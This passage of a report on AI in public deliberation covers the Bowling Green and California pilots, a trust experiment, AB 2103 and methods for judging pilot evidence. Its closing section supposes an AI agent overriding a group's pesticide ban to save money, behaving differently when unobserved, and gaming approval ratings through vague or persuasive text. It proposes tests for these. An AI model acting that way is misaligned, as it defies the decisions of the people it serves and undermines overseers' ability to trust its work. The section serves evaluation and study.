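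But these figures apply to people who had not done the interview. For those who had, the researchers' model implies a gain in trust of only about 0.18, which is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of fewer than 50. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so took the loss harder. The interview did make people feel more heard (0.51). In most real processes, people give their views before the decision, so the smaller gain in trust may be more realistic.

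The comparison between interviewed and other participants is also less reliable than the comparison between those who saw the display and those who did not. The interviewed participants had returned a week after a long conversation, while the researchers recruited the others separately. People willing to return may already have differed from the others.

Participants who saw the display considered others more rational and more worthy of respect, but they were not significantly more curious about them or more willing to talk to them. In follow-up interviews, some wanted to continue the conversation, while one doubted that meeting people with opposing views would end well for anyone. Hearing why a stranger wants a $30 minimum wage may be enough to make someone respect that view, but it doesn't give them practice at disagreeing in person.

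### Trust in a decision that nobody made

To make the invented decisions convincing, Fulay and colleagues showed each person real participants' profiles, selected to fit the result. Someone who supported the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, but hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles came from real participants.

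This was a sensible way to give everyone a comparable experience of losing. It also means the display increased trust in decisions no group had made. An organiser who chose profiles to justify a decision already taken might get the same increase, so higher trust alone can't show that a process deserved it. To use such a display honestly, organisers should at least show every participant the same crowd and publish how they chose the featured profiles.

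The experiment also doesn't show what would happen with real stakes. Nobody's wages depended on the result, and it is easy to promise to abide by a decision that will never take effect. Participants received $10 an hour and had approval ratings above 95% from earlier tasks, so they were probably more cooperative than the average resident at an angry meeting.

The group that received neither tool saw only a proposal and a result, which the researchers acknowledge may have been an artificially weak comparison. Several participants in the follow-up interviews wanted something simpler than a map of recorded voices, such as a vote count or a short explanation of why a proposal had failed. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit that information alone would have produced.

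A city could test this during a participatory budget by showing the display to one random group of voters and a plain written explanation to another, then asking supporters of losing projects whether they thought the result was fair. It could also check how many of those supporters voted the following year, which would be better evidence of acceptance than a survey answer.

### People who would rather not take part

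Some people may stay away because AI is involved, and surveys of participants would miss their objections. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read about a deliberation in which either AI or humans carried out tasks such as moderating the discussion. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the deliberation to be worse.

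The reluctance was stronger among people who considered AI risky and weaker among those who thought it benefited society. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI rather than education or income. An assembly that used AI could have too few members who distrust the technology, even if it matched the population on age, gender and region. This would be especially a problem if the subject were AI, as in California's 2026 exercise.

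People who are reluctant after reading about a system may become less so once they use it. The satisfied participants in Finland's test of automated moderation had already agreed to take part, so their experience doesn't show how the people who declined would have felt. Organisers could directly measure how mentioning the AI affects participation by including it in a random half of their invitations and comparing how many people accept. They should still tell everyone who accepts about the AI before the event begins.

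### What became of Bowling Green's votes

The Bowling Green conversation has led to a strategic plan, Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026), which the project's leaders presented to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. Eight groups of volunteers had reviewed the public's ideas, combined them with their own and written recommendations. Innovation Engine, the local firm that helped run the conversation, condensed the recommendations into nine priorities with guidance from a steering committee of officials and a chamber of commerce representative.

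Much of the plan fits what residents said online, but in several cases the work had already begun:

| In the plan | What residents said online | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Riverfront development | Broad support for improvements | Parks and whitewater activities in development |
| Support for new businesses | Strong support, including for small firms | An innovation campus in a former shopping mall |
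| More venues for live performance | More ideas about entertainment than any other subject | No specific project mentioned |
| More specialist healthcare | A popular idea | No specific project mentioned |

The riverfront park is the clearest example of the problem. A local television report from March 2026, which the plan lists among its resources, described the park as making progress as part of the BG 2050 initiative. The public's votes may have strengthened the case for the park, but they can't be the reason for work that was already under way. The votes are more likely to have influenced the recommendations in the two rows without an existing project. But the volunteers included healthcare managers and people from the tourism industry, who might have recommended the same things without a million votes.

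The plan doesn't identify any project that officials added, changed or dropped because of the online conversation. It presents its priorities as recommendations, most of them without a cost or a deadline. The votes may still have influenced volunteers who read the results, but nobody outside the groups can check, because the plan doesn't trace its recommendations to particular ideas or votes.

The votes may matter more for a second document, the comprehensive plan that the county is preparing for its 2027 planning cycle. The plan will guide zoning and public investment. An analysis completed in April 2026 sorts residents' ideas under the plan's headings, such as housing and transport. It uses a "consensus index" to separate ideas that every opinion group liked, ideas that every group disliked, and ideas that divided the groups.

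The analysis is more useful to planners than the headline figures on agreement because it also reports opposition. For example, residents disliked proposals for more billboards along the interstate highway and reacted badly to branding the city as an "AI capital". They agreed that housing should be more affordable but were divided over rent regulation and taxes to fund affordable housing. However, the index depends on how the software grouped people, as does Polis's own cross-group score.

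The two documents also show how priorities can change between the public's input and a committee's plan. In the analysis, walkability is one of the clearest priorities in all the data, and congestion, especially on Scottsville Road, is among residents' most immediate concerns. The strategic plan's passage on transport is mainly about helping people get to work and school. It mentions greenways and alternatives to driving, but not sidewalks or Scottsville Road. The first of the plan's nine priorities is to coordinate how the region presents itself to outsiders.

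This may be reasonable, since sidewalks and traffic belong in a comprehensive plan and a strategic plan can focus on other things. If the 2027 plan funds sidewalks that earlier plans left out, the votes will plausibly have contributed. The strongest evidence of their influence would be a project that officials had intended to build but abandoned after seeing the results. The strategic plan recommends five-year cycles with milestones after one and three years, so the county will have regular chances to publish what it changed and why.

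### What California did with its comments

California's officials have made stronger claims about how much the pilots influenced decisions, but most are equally hard to check. The wildfire pilot ended with an action plan that put immediate community support and long-term infrastructure first, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. The state promised that these priorities would guide officials, but almost any later recovery decision could be said to fulfil that promise.

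In July 2025, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) credited the pilot's first phase with several early actions, including technology to speed up building permits. Officials would probably have tackled slow permits anyway, because they are such an obvious obstacle after a fire, though survivors' comments may have helped.

Later progress on permits doesn't settle whether officials acted on participants' input. *One year after Los Angeles firestorms, California continues all-of-government community recovery efforts*, from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), reports that local governments were issuing rebuilding permits nearly three times faster than they issued comparable permits before the fires. It also attributes 26 executive orders to feedback from survivors, local communities and first responders, which includes far more than the input from one website. The state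 doesn't issue residential permits, so the faster service also depended on local governments, which the governor had been pressing to act.

The exercise for state employees has a similar problem with timing. In February 2026, the Office of the Governor of California (2026) announced that some of the employees' ideas were already being put into practice, in areas such as staff retention, technology and management culture. But a large government is always changing something in areas this broad. According to ACSS, the exercise came from a July 2025 executive order that also included instructions for agencies to streamline hiring, procurement and contracts. Agencies had therefore been told to make some of these changes before employees suggested anything.

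The state could show that the comments made a difference by publishing, for each change, the employee's suggestion, what the agency had planned beforehand, what it did and when. Even ten well-documented cases would be more convincing than a statement that some ideas were in use. It is too early to expect many results from the exercise on AI and work, whose report came out in October 2026.

### A law that makes the programme permanent

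Engaged California began as an administrative programme, which a later governor could have ended at will. Assembly member Jacqui Irwin introduced AB 2103 to write the programme into law. The legislature passed the bill with little dispute, and the governor approved it on 19 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) lists it as Chapter 332 of that year's statutes. The programme will have a legal basis from 1 January 2027.

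The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), gives different duties to different parts of the government:

| Who | What the law requires or allows |
|---|---|
| The Speaker of the Assembly, the leader of the Senate or the Secretary of Government Operations | May choose a topic, which must be one on which the state could reasonably act |
| The Office of Data and Innovation | Must run the platform, seek a diverse group of participants and report each year on the results |
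| Agencies with relevant expertise | Must help with outreach and supply data |
| Outside organisations that provide money | May not help to choose topics or take part in the deliberation |

Agencies don't have to adopt the recommendations or explain why they reject them. The nearest thing to a duty to respond is an annual report, in which the office must tell the legislature's budget committee what participants recommended, whether the government implemented earlier recommendations, and whether doing so helped with the original problem.

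This reporting rule became stronger as the bill moved through the legislature. The first version only allowed the office to include recommendations, agency responses and actions in its report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2103* (2026). The committee proposed a compulsory list instead, but left out agency responses. The office therefore has to report when a recommendation was not implemented, but does not have to report the agency's objections to it.

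Other amendments gave elected leaders more control. The original bill had the office choose topics after consulting people who might include members of the public. The final law leaves the choice to the three officials, and residents have no way to force a subject onto the agenda. The committee also removed a requirement that topics involve differing perspectives. Officials could therefore limit topics to those on which they expect to like the answer, though nothing suggests that they plan to.

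The law better protects the program from a governor who wants to abolish it, but it does not guarantee that any deliberations will happen. The first version would have given the program continuous access to money it received. Under the final version, the office has to run a deliberation only if someone has chosen a topic and one of three conditions holds: the legislature funds the program, another state body pays, or the governor has declared a state of emergency. Otherwise, the program could have a website but hold no deliberations.

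The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), an analysis written for members before their vote, lists no opposition. It estimates that the outreach and data work could cost agencies more than $150,000 a year in total, with no extra funding. The lack of opposition is understandable because the law requires little of anyone. A bill that required agencies to answer every recommendation would probably have faced more opposition.

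### Whether listening without a duty to respond builds trust

Supporters think the programme can build trust by reaching people whom hearings and written consultations miss. In the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, Nick Maduros, the Secretary of Government Operations, describes the wildfire pilot as an example of how to get feedback outside traditional channels as issues arise. Irwin argues that hearings and public comment don't always capture the full diversity of California's communities. Project Liberty, which works on deliberation platforms and so has an interest in their spread, supported the bill for similar reasons.

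Their case is reasonable on access. A fire survivor in temporary housing can answer questions on a phone more easily than attend a hearing in Sacramento. AI also lets a small team read thousands of comments while the issue is still current. Even when officials have already decided to act, comments can show them where a policy is failing, though this influence rarely leaves a clear record.

Critics can reply that the same tools make it easy to appear to listen. An agency can collect thousands of comments, publish an attractive summary within weeks and carry on with its original plans. Engaged California describes its process as one that "shapes policy—before decisions are made", but the new law doesn't require officials to wait for the public's recommendations before deciding, or to refer to them when they do. Bowling Green residents have even less assurance, since the strategic plan doesn't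 promise a reply to anyone who contributed.

Fulay and colleagues' experiment gives critics some support, because participants trusted decisions more after seeing a convincing display even though their votes could not affect the result. If people respond to presentation as well as influence, a government could gain trust while ignoring what they say. The effect might not last, because residents can eventually see whether projects such as sidewalks get built. One participant already judged the process by its results, saying, "When it went my way... they must have listened."

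Neither side has the evidence it needs, because the California figures measure participation and the claims about government action don't separate the effect of the comments from other causes. To test whether the programme builds trust, the state would have to survey the same participants before the exercise, soon afterwards, and again a year or two later, when they know what the government did. It would also need a comparison group, since trust in government can change for many other reasons.

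Officials have good reasons not to be bound by the few thousand self-selected participants in the AI exercise. They could still be required to tell those people, within six months, which recommendations they accept, which they reject and why. This would address much of the criticism. It would take staff time, but public bodies in Deschutes County did reply to their assembly.

In the experiment's follow-up interviews, people who had lost also wanted reasons for the decision. One said majority support wasn't a sufficient reason and asked whether the policy would be good for business. A public reply could give such reasons. It would also make token consultation harder, because an agency that rejected everything would have to do so openly. California's next annual report is due by 1 February 2027, a month after the law takes effect. If the office applies the new rules straight away, that report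 should give the legislature its first official account of which recommendations the state has carried out.

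## How to judge the evidence from a pilot

Eight questions help separate what AI contributed to a collective decision from what would have happened without it. They apply to a government's annual report as well as a laboratory experiment.

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Who took part? | Treating volunteers' views as the public's |
| 2. What did the evaluators compare the AI with? | Crediting AI with changes that any discussion would produce |
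| 3. What did they measure? | Counting a convenience, such as hours saved, as a gain for democracy |
| 4. Who scored the results? | Treating a language model's preferences as people's |
| 5. Who paid for the evaluation? | Seeing only the results that suit the tool's makers |
| 6. What was at stake? | Expecting people in a real dispute to behave as they do in an exercise |
| 7. How long did anyone follow the effects? | Taking a brief reaction for a lasting change |
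| 8. Which model did they use? | Assuming that a new system shares an old one's faults or strengths |

### Why a bigger turnout doesn't cure self-selection

Suppose a tenth of a city's residents choose to take part in an online consultation, and 70% of them back a proposal. Among the residents who stay away, only 45% back it. True support is

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 45% = 47.5%

The organisers would announce a large majority for something that fewer than half the residents want. Their error is the share of people who stayed away multiplied by the gap in support between those who took part and those who didn't, or 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 percentage points. If the gap remained at 25 points, turnout would have to reach 92% to reduce the error to two points.

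In a city of 100,000, the usual margin of error for 10,000 participants is about 0.9 points either way. If the organisers attract another 10,000 people of the same kind, and 70% of them also back the proposal, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points, but the result is still 70% and true support is still 47.5%. The organisers are now more confident in the wrong answer. The margin of error only accounts for chance variation in a random sample, and the organisers did not select these participants at random.

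Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, uses a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng to show how much information such a sample loses:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that took part, σ measures how much opinions vary, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and supporting the proposal. In the example, ρ is only 0.15, yet the 10,000 participants give an estimate about as accurate as one from five residents chosen at random.

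Real surveys can lose almost as much. Chooi examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but the 4,222 responses from Texas predicted Donald Trump's share of the vote only about as well as a random sample of 19 people would have. Some of that error came from respondents who didn't vote, but the survey also underestimated Trump's support among confirmed voters. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey of about 25,000 people overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points in mid-2021. A more carefully designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14 points.

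### What random invitations and weighting can repair

Random invitations reduce self-selection but don't remove it. In Finland's test of automated moderation, only about 2% of the random sample took part. Organisers could estimate the remaining bias by choosing a small random sample of the people who declined the invitation and paying them to answer one or two questions about the issue.

Weighting counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose 80% of the participants in the example own their homes, compared with half of all residents. Among participants, 75% of owners and 50% of renters back the proposal, which gives the overall figure of 70%. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 62.5%. That removes only a third of the error. The rest remains because participants were more supportive of the proposal than similar residents who did not take part. Weighting also requires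 information about participants, which Bowling Green did not collect.

Readers should also check whether a description of a sample applies to all the participants. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls all 5,734 participants in the Habermas Machine experiments a representative sample. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that the developers trained the machine on a convenience sample with too few people over 65, and used a representative sample only to check whether the results held up.

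### Which traits an assembly should match

An assembly can match the population on age, gender and region and still have an unusual mix of opinions. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) investigated which traits matter to people. Its two surveys, with 1,727 UK respondents in total, repeatedly showed each respondent two invented assembly members and asked which would represent them better. The profiles listed seven traits, such as age, education and region, plus the member's political party, concern about climate change, or both.

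When respondents chose members for an assembly on general issues, party mattered most. For a climate assembly, climate concern mattered most if the profiles didn't mention party. If the profiles listed both, party mattered most, followed by climate concern and then the demographic traits. Demographics still mattered, especially to younger respondents. For the general assembly, respondents aged 16 to 29 chose members from other age groups 21 percentage points less often than members from their own.

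The researchers then tested whether ordinary quotas would balance climate concern without anyone measuring it. They repeatedly drew panels of 40 people from the first survey's 1,151 respondents and compared each panel's mix of climate views with all the respondents'. With purely random selection, an average of 3.8 of the 40 seats would have had to go to people with different climate views for the mixes to match. Quotas on the seven demographic traits made no difference, and adding a quota on party reduced the number only to 3.6. A quota on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

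Organisers who want a balance of opinion on an issue should therefore ask people about that issue when recruiting them. To set the quota, they also need to know what the whole population thinks, which Chooi's results show can be hard to find out.

The surveys are a limited guide to designing assemblies. Respondents, recruited through the paid survey site Prolific, judged invented individuals rather than whole panels. Someone who wants a representative with the same politics may also accept that an assembly needs members who disagree. When the second survey asked what else would help, the most common suggestions were about how members deliberate, such as whether they listen and keep an open mind, which a quota can't easily guarantee.

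### Comparing AI with a person and with a form

Comparing opinions before and after people use a tool does not show that the tool caused the change, though many pilots rely on this comparison. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In the study, 391 groups of three Americans discussed policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, members of some groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning, others answered similar questions on a written form, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

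During the discussions, the distance between the most extreme opinions in each chatbot group shrank by an average of 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. It also shrank by 0.45 points in the groups that used the form and 0.37 in those that watched the video, so about two-thirds of the change occurred without any preparation. In a before-and-after study of the chatbot groups alone, all of the change would have appeared to come from the chatbot.

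Comparing the chatbot with a written form helped show whether people needed a chatbot or just the questions. Compared with the video groups, discussions were better by 0.31 standard deviations in the chatbot groups but by only 0.05 in the form groups.

A city that wanted to test an AI mediator could use a similar design with three arms:

| Arm | How the group gets its statement |
|---|---|
| AI | A language model drafts a statement and revises it after members criticise it |
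| Trained human | An experienced mediator does the same, with the same information |
| Simple template | Members fill in a form with what they agree on, what they dispute and what they still need to know |

Comparing the AI with the template shows whether the AI adds anything to a basic structure, and comparing it with the human shows whether it could replace a skilled person. If neither beats the template, the task may not need a mediator, or the evaluators' measure may be too crude to detect good mediation.

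The trial would work like this:

1. The city recruits everyone in the same way, forms groups and assigns whole groups to the three arms by lottery. It does this separately for each topic, so that no arm gets more than its share of difficult questions.
2. Every group gets the same briefing and the same amount of time.
3. Many different people serve as human mediators. With only two, the trial would mainly test those two people.
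4. Participants rate their own group's statement, and outside raters score all the statements without knowing who wrote them.
5. The evaluators publish their main measure in advance and report on every group they assigned, including any that broke up early.

### Why the group is the unit of analysis

Six people in the same discussion hear the same arguments and may follow the same confident speaker, so their answers aren't six independent pieces of evidence. A standard formula estimates how much independent evidence they provide:

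effective number of people = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the size of each group, and r measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With 50 groups of six and an r of 0.2, the 300 participants count as 150 independent people. If r is 1, they count as 50, one for each group. An evaluator who treated them as 300 independent people would overstate the certainty of the result and might mistake a chance difference for an effect of the AI.

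The simplest solution is to give each group one score and compare the groups, as Li and colleagues did for their main measure. This requires many groups. They had about 130 in each arm, enough by their calculation to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. With 22 groups per arm, roughly the number in the Finnish experiment, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Few cities could organise hundreds of groups, but several cities could run the same trial and pool their results.

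### Why hours saved are not a democratic gain

*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes efficiency from four democratic goods: inclusiveness (who is present and heard), popular control (how much people influence the decision), considered judgement (how well they think it through) and transparency (whether they and the public can see how it works). Hours saved measure only efficiency. Consult analysed 50,000 comments on the water sector in two hours, but that doesn't show that more people had a say or that the comments had more influence.

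A government could use the savings to make the process more democratic, for example by sending staff to neighbourhoods where few people had replied. The evaluators would then need to measure whether more people there took part.

Judging a tool by how many hours it takes to use can make a good tool look bad. Ohren and colleagues recommend "meaningful frictions", features that deliberately slow people down so they question what the AI produces. They tried this in four workshops in 2024, in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. That is too few to show that such features improve decisions, but if they do, a better tool could take longer to use.

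Evaluators can measure the democratic goods more directly by recording whose proposals make it into the final text, what officials changed, whether participants can explain their opponents' best argument, and whether people can find out what happened to their comments. They should also report results separately for small groups, because high average accuracy can hide the loss of a minority's views.

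### When a language model does the scoring

Language models can score thousands of texts cheaply, but they often disagree with people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares models' ratings of AI-written summaries with ratings by 900 people in the US. For general-purpose models, the correlation never exceeded 0.4 on measures such as how well a summary represented the rater's own opinion. Only one person gave each rating, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between people. But a small model trained on human ratings reached about 0.48, while the best general-purpose model averaged about 0.20, so the general-purpose models were missing something people cared about.

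AI judges may also favor AI text over human text. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small language models choose between human and machine summaries of the same articles. The models rarely preferred the human summary. In many cases they picked the summary in the same position, first or last, even after the researchers swapped the order. The researchers didn't ask people which summaries were better, so some of the machine summaries may have been better. But in a three-arm trial, a judge biased towards AI text could make the AI look better than the human mediator when it wasn't.

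Scores can also change when the same judge rates the same text again, according to *Rating Roulette* (2025), although newer and larger models generally match people's ratings better.

Li and colleagues' experiment shows how to check an AI judge, and why one overall figure isn't enough. They used one language model both as the chatbot and to score the later discussions. The model wasn't scoring its own text, but people who had just talked to it might have picked up ways of arguing that it rates highly. Its scores broadly matched those of a second model. They also broadly matched the ratings people gave to 108 of the messages, with a correlation of 0.70 for the total score.

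However, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.05 for respect towards the groups a policy affects. Most messages got the same score on this measure, which makes a high correlation hard to get. Still, the human ratings give little support to Li and colleagues' claim that this kind of respect was one reason the chatbot improved discussions between people who disagreed.

### When a language model replaces the participants

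A simulation is harder to check than a judge, because there is usually no record of what the absent people would have decided. The researchers who simulated South Korea's nuclear debate could see that their models got it wrong only because real citizens had already held it. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three conditions that should hold before simulated people influence a policy:

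- Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. Historical data may reflect past discrimination, so developers should also check the model against what members of the group report, and state what it can't capture.
- Developers should not simulate people without their participation. Members of the affected group should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, test the model and have a formal chance to contest how officials interpret it.
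- Nobody should use a simulation without accountability. The official record should show who commissioned it and who made each important choice, and the body that commissioned it should not control the tests of whether it works.

Luo and colleagues want these conditions to apply even to accurate simulations, because accuracy can make them more dangerous. An accurate model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to drive people out.

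The second condition is the most demanding. The OECD agrees that simulations can't replace a government's duty to involve citizens, but suggests they might be useful for representing future generations. Taken literally, the condition would forbid this, since people who don't exist yet can't take part. It also removes much of the saving, because a city that has recruited people to help build a simulation could simply ask them about the policy. That is a good argument against simulating people for a single decision, but a weaker one when researchers want to try out dozens of procedures before choosing one for a real assembly.

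The condition doesn't solve the problem of self-selection either. Luo and colleagues would conclude that the model had failed if it conflicted with the community's reports, but the people who choose to report may also be unrepresentative of the community.

### Money, stakes and time

Most of the evidence on these tools comes from the people who built them, and they can make a tool look good just by choosing which results to emphasise. If a tool has no effect and its developers test ten independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result. Announcing the main measure in advance prevents this. Publishing the data, as the Habermas Machine's developers have done, lets others check the analysis. A city considering a large contract should also pay for an evaluation by someone with no stake in the result.

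Paid participants may behave differently from residents affected by the decision. A city can test for this by starting with a small but real decision, such as how to spend a neighbourhood budget.

The timing of the measurements matters too. Just after talking to Li and colleagues' chatbot, people reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than those who had watched the video, but this difference was no longer significant after the group discussion. While preparing, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of video watchers. But by the end of the session, opinions had moved by about the same amount in both groups, so the chatbot had led people to reconsider earlier without changing their minds more overall.

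If an effect can disappear within a half-hour session, evaluators should check for it again after several months. Few have the opportunity, since 32 of the OECD's 50 cases were pilots or one-off projects.

### What a newer model could change

The Habermas Machine experiments took place in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, and many of the other studies used models that are now old. Newer models will probably write clearer statements, make fewer labelling errors and be less sensitive to the order of a list. A city can cheaply rerun a test on its own stored comments, and should do so before relying on an old error rate. It should also record exactly which model and prompt it used, because a supplier may replace the model during a pilot.

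An older model can outperform a newer one at a particular task. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the Habermas Machine's small, dated reward model predicted people's preferences better than a large, state-of-the-art general model, because the developers had trained it on people's rankings.

Better models won't change the findings about who attends and who holds power. A model that writes perfect summaries doesn't give a carer a free evening or oblige an agency to answer a recommendation. Other findings may change. People may become more willing to join discussions run by AI as they get used to it, and AI representatives may start to sound less alike, but only new tests with real participants can show whether either has happened.

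The table applies the eight questions to five of the main pilots and experiments. The Finnish experiment had the fairest comparison, while Bowling Green had nearly 8,000 participants but no comparison.

| Question | Bowling Green | Consult on disability benefits | Finnish experiment | Habermas Machine | Habermolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Volunteers | People who chose to reply | Randomly invited people who accepted | Mostly a convenience sample | Volunteers |
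| Comparison | None | Human reviewers | Human moderators | Amateur human mediators | Other drafting methods |
| Main measure | Agreement with ideas | Matching labels | Opinions and experience | Preference for statements | Representativeness and actionability |
| Who scored it | Participants | Reviewers who saw the AI's labels | Participants | Participants and outside raters | Language models |
| Who evaluated it | Mostly the organisers and partners | The government unit that built it | University researchers | Its developers | Its developers |
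| Stakes | Advice for a county plan | A real policy | No binding decision | None | None |
| Follow-up | A plan a year later | None | To the end of the event | To the end of the session | None |
| Effect of a newer model | Small, since people's votes set the agreement rates | Probably fewer errors | Small, since timers and queues do most of the work | Probably better text | Possibly more distinct opinions |

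## What a pilot can show about alignment to a group

To do what a group wants, a system has to state each member's view correctly, combine the views by a rule the group would accept, and act on the result even when it could do something else. A system can do one of these well and fail at the others, but reports on pilots often merge them into a single claim, such as that the system "represents" its users.

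Suppose nine people share a community garden, and an AI agent surveys them, drafts policies and orders supplies. Six members want to ban pesticides and three want to keep using them. The agent might record someone's view wrongly. It might record all nine views correctly but combine them by a rule that the three in the minority consider unfair. Or it might settle on a ban everyone accepts as legitimate but order weedkiller anyway, because it is cheaper than paying someone to weed.

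| What the system has to do | What would test it | Pilots and studies that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| State each view correctly | People check what the system wrote or predicted for them | Checks on comment labels, corrections to Habermolt's agents, predictions of Brazilians' policy choices |
| Combine views by an acceptable rule | People accept the rule before they know who will win, and still accept it after losing | Budget votes counted in several ways, experiments on losers' consent |
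| Act on the result | The system has both an opportunity and a reason to do something else | Agents that cast votes or spend money, models trained on rules from the public |

Replay studies are useful for the first row because researchers can compare a prediction with the choice a person actually made. They can also show how much the result depends on the rule, but not whether the losers would have accepted that result. Jarrett and colleagues' test judges an agent by the group's outcome. It therefore covers the first two rows together, and an agent that makes a mistake can still pass if the rule keeps the mistake from affecting the outcome.

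There is very little evidence for the last row. Most of the tools in these pilots produce text for officials, who then decide what to do. Consult has no way to act against a ministry's decision, so its record can't be used to predict how an agent with a budget would behave. To find out, organisers could give an agent the group's decision and a tempting reason to break it, and vary whether anyone appears to be checking.

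### Nine gardeners and three texts

Suppose the agent drafts three texts for the gardeners:

- **Bland:** members should take care with chemicals.
- **Sharp:** the garden bans pesticides from next spring.
- **Pair:** one statement argues for a ban and another argues against it, with no decision.

Each member rates, from 0 to 10, how happy they would be for the group to adopt the text and how well any part of it states their own view.

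| Text | Adopting it: the six | Adopting it: the three | Adopting it: average | Own view: the six | Own view: the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sharp | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Pair | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 10 | 10 |

The bland text is best for keeping the least happy member as happy as possible, because nobody rates it below 6. The sharp text is best for getting the highest average rating or choosing the option most people prefer. The pair is best for letting all members see their own view stated accurately.

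Researchers have built all these aims into real systems. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that its developers tested with several rules, ranging from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Proportional slates are a larger version of the pair.

An organiser could report high endorsement for any of the three. If a rating of 5 or more counts as acceptance, all nine members accept both the bland text and the pair. The sharp text has the highest average, and two-thirds of the members give it full marks. A reader who saw only the best figure for each couldn't tell that the bland text has almost no content, the sharp text overrides a third of the group, and the pair leaves the dispute unresolved.

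Collective Dialogues, a team funded by OpenAI's grant programme on democratic input to AI, found that every session included a few people who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions. Majority voting produced policies that these people strongly opposed. The team instead designed its process to look for policies with strong support on both sides, which is a different aim from finding what the majority prefers.

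### Arrow's theorem

With only two options, majority voting works well. Six gardeners prefer the sharp text to the bland one, so the sharp text wins six to three. The pair is then added as a third option, and each option gets two points for a first choice and one for a second. The six rank the options sharp, bland, pair, and the other three members rank them bland, pair, sharp. The sharp and bland texts get 12 points each, and the pair gets three. Adding the pair has turned a clear win into a tie, even though all nine members like it less than the bland text.

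In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. It lists conditions that most people would want such a rule to meet:

1. The rule works for any rankings people might submit, and the group's ranking never goes round in a circle.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
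3. The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
4. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions. The points rule breaks the third, as the gardeners found. Comparing options two at a time by majority vote meets the third but can produce a circle, which breaks the first. The Schulze method removes the circles, but in doing so breaks the third condition.

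So when reasonable rules disagree, the question of what the group wants has no answer until someone chooses a rule. Some answers are still worse than others. All nine gardeners prefer the bland text to the pair, so a rule that ranked the pair higher would be a bad one. Different rules also often lead to similar results. When Low and colleagues recounted the rankings from Habermolt with another method, the winning statements scored only five percentage points lower for representativeness with each of the two AI judges.

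Rating options instead of ranking them avoids the theorem. But adding up ratings assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

A pilot can test whether a system follows its stated rule, for example by having someone recount the ballots and check that the same option wins. It can also measure how many people accept the rule. It can't settle which rule is right, because that depends on how much weight a minority's objection deserves, which more data can't determine. Letting the group vote on the rule doesn't settle it either, since someone has to decide how to count that vote. Organisers can announce the rule before anyone votes, and name it whenever they say that a system is aligned with the group.

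### What high endorsement can hide

A system that writes many drafts and keeps the one with the best predicted ratings will favour whatever raises ratings, which may be accuracy but could also be vagueness. If the gardeners' agent earned a point for each member who accepted its text, it would earn nine for the bland text and six for the ban. Dong and colleagues' finding that ambiguous proposals didn't attract broader support is somewhat reassuring, but it came from proposals in public discussions, not from a system trained to win approval.

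The other risk is persuasion. A system could learn to write text that persuades people to agree with it, rather than text that reflects the views they already hold. The text might open by saying that everyone's concerns have been heard, or save one side's best argument for last. Participants would then honestly give it high ratings, and the evaluator's figures would look the same as if the system had described their views well.

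One way to look for persuasion is to ask people again later. Suppose endorsement of an AI's text falls from 80% on the day to 60% a month later, while endorsement of a human mediator's text falls from 75% to 70%. Opinions drift anyway, so the fall for the human text serves as a baseline. The larger fall for the AI's text suggests that some of its initial support came from persuasion that wore off. This check would miss lasting persuasion, because people's ratings would stay high.

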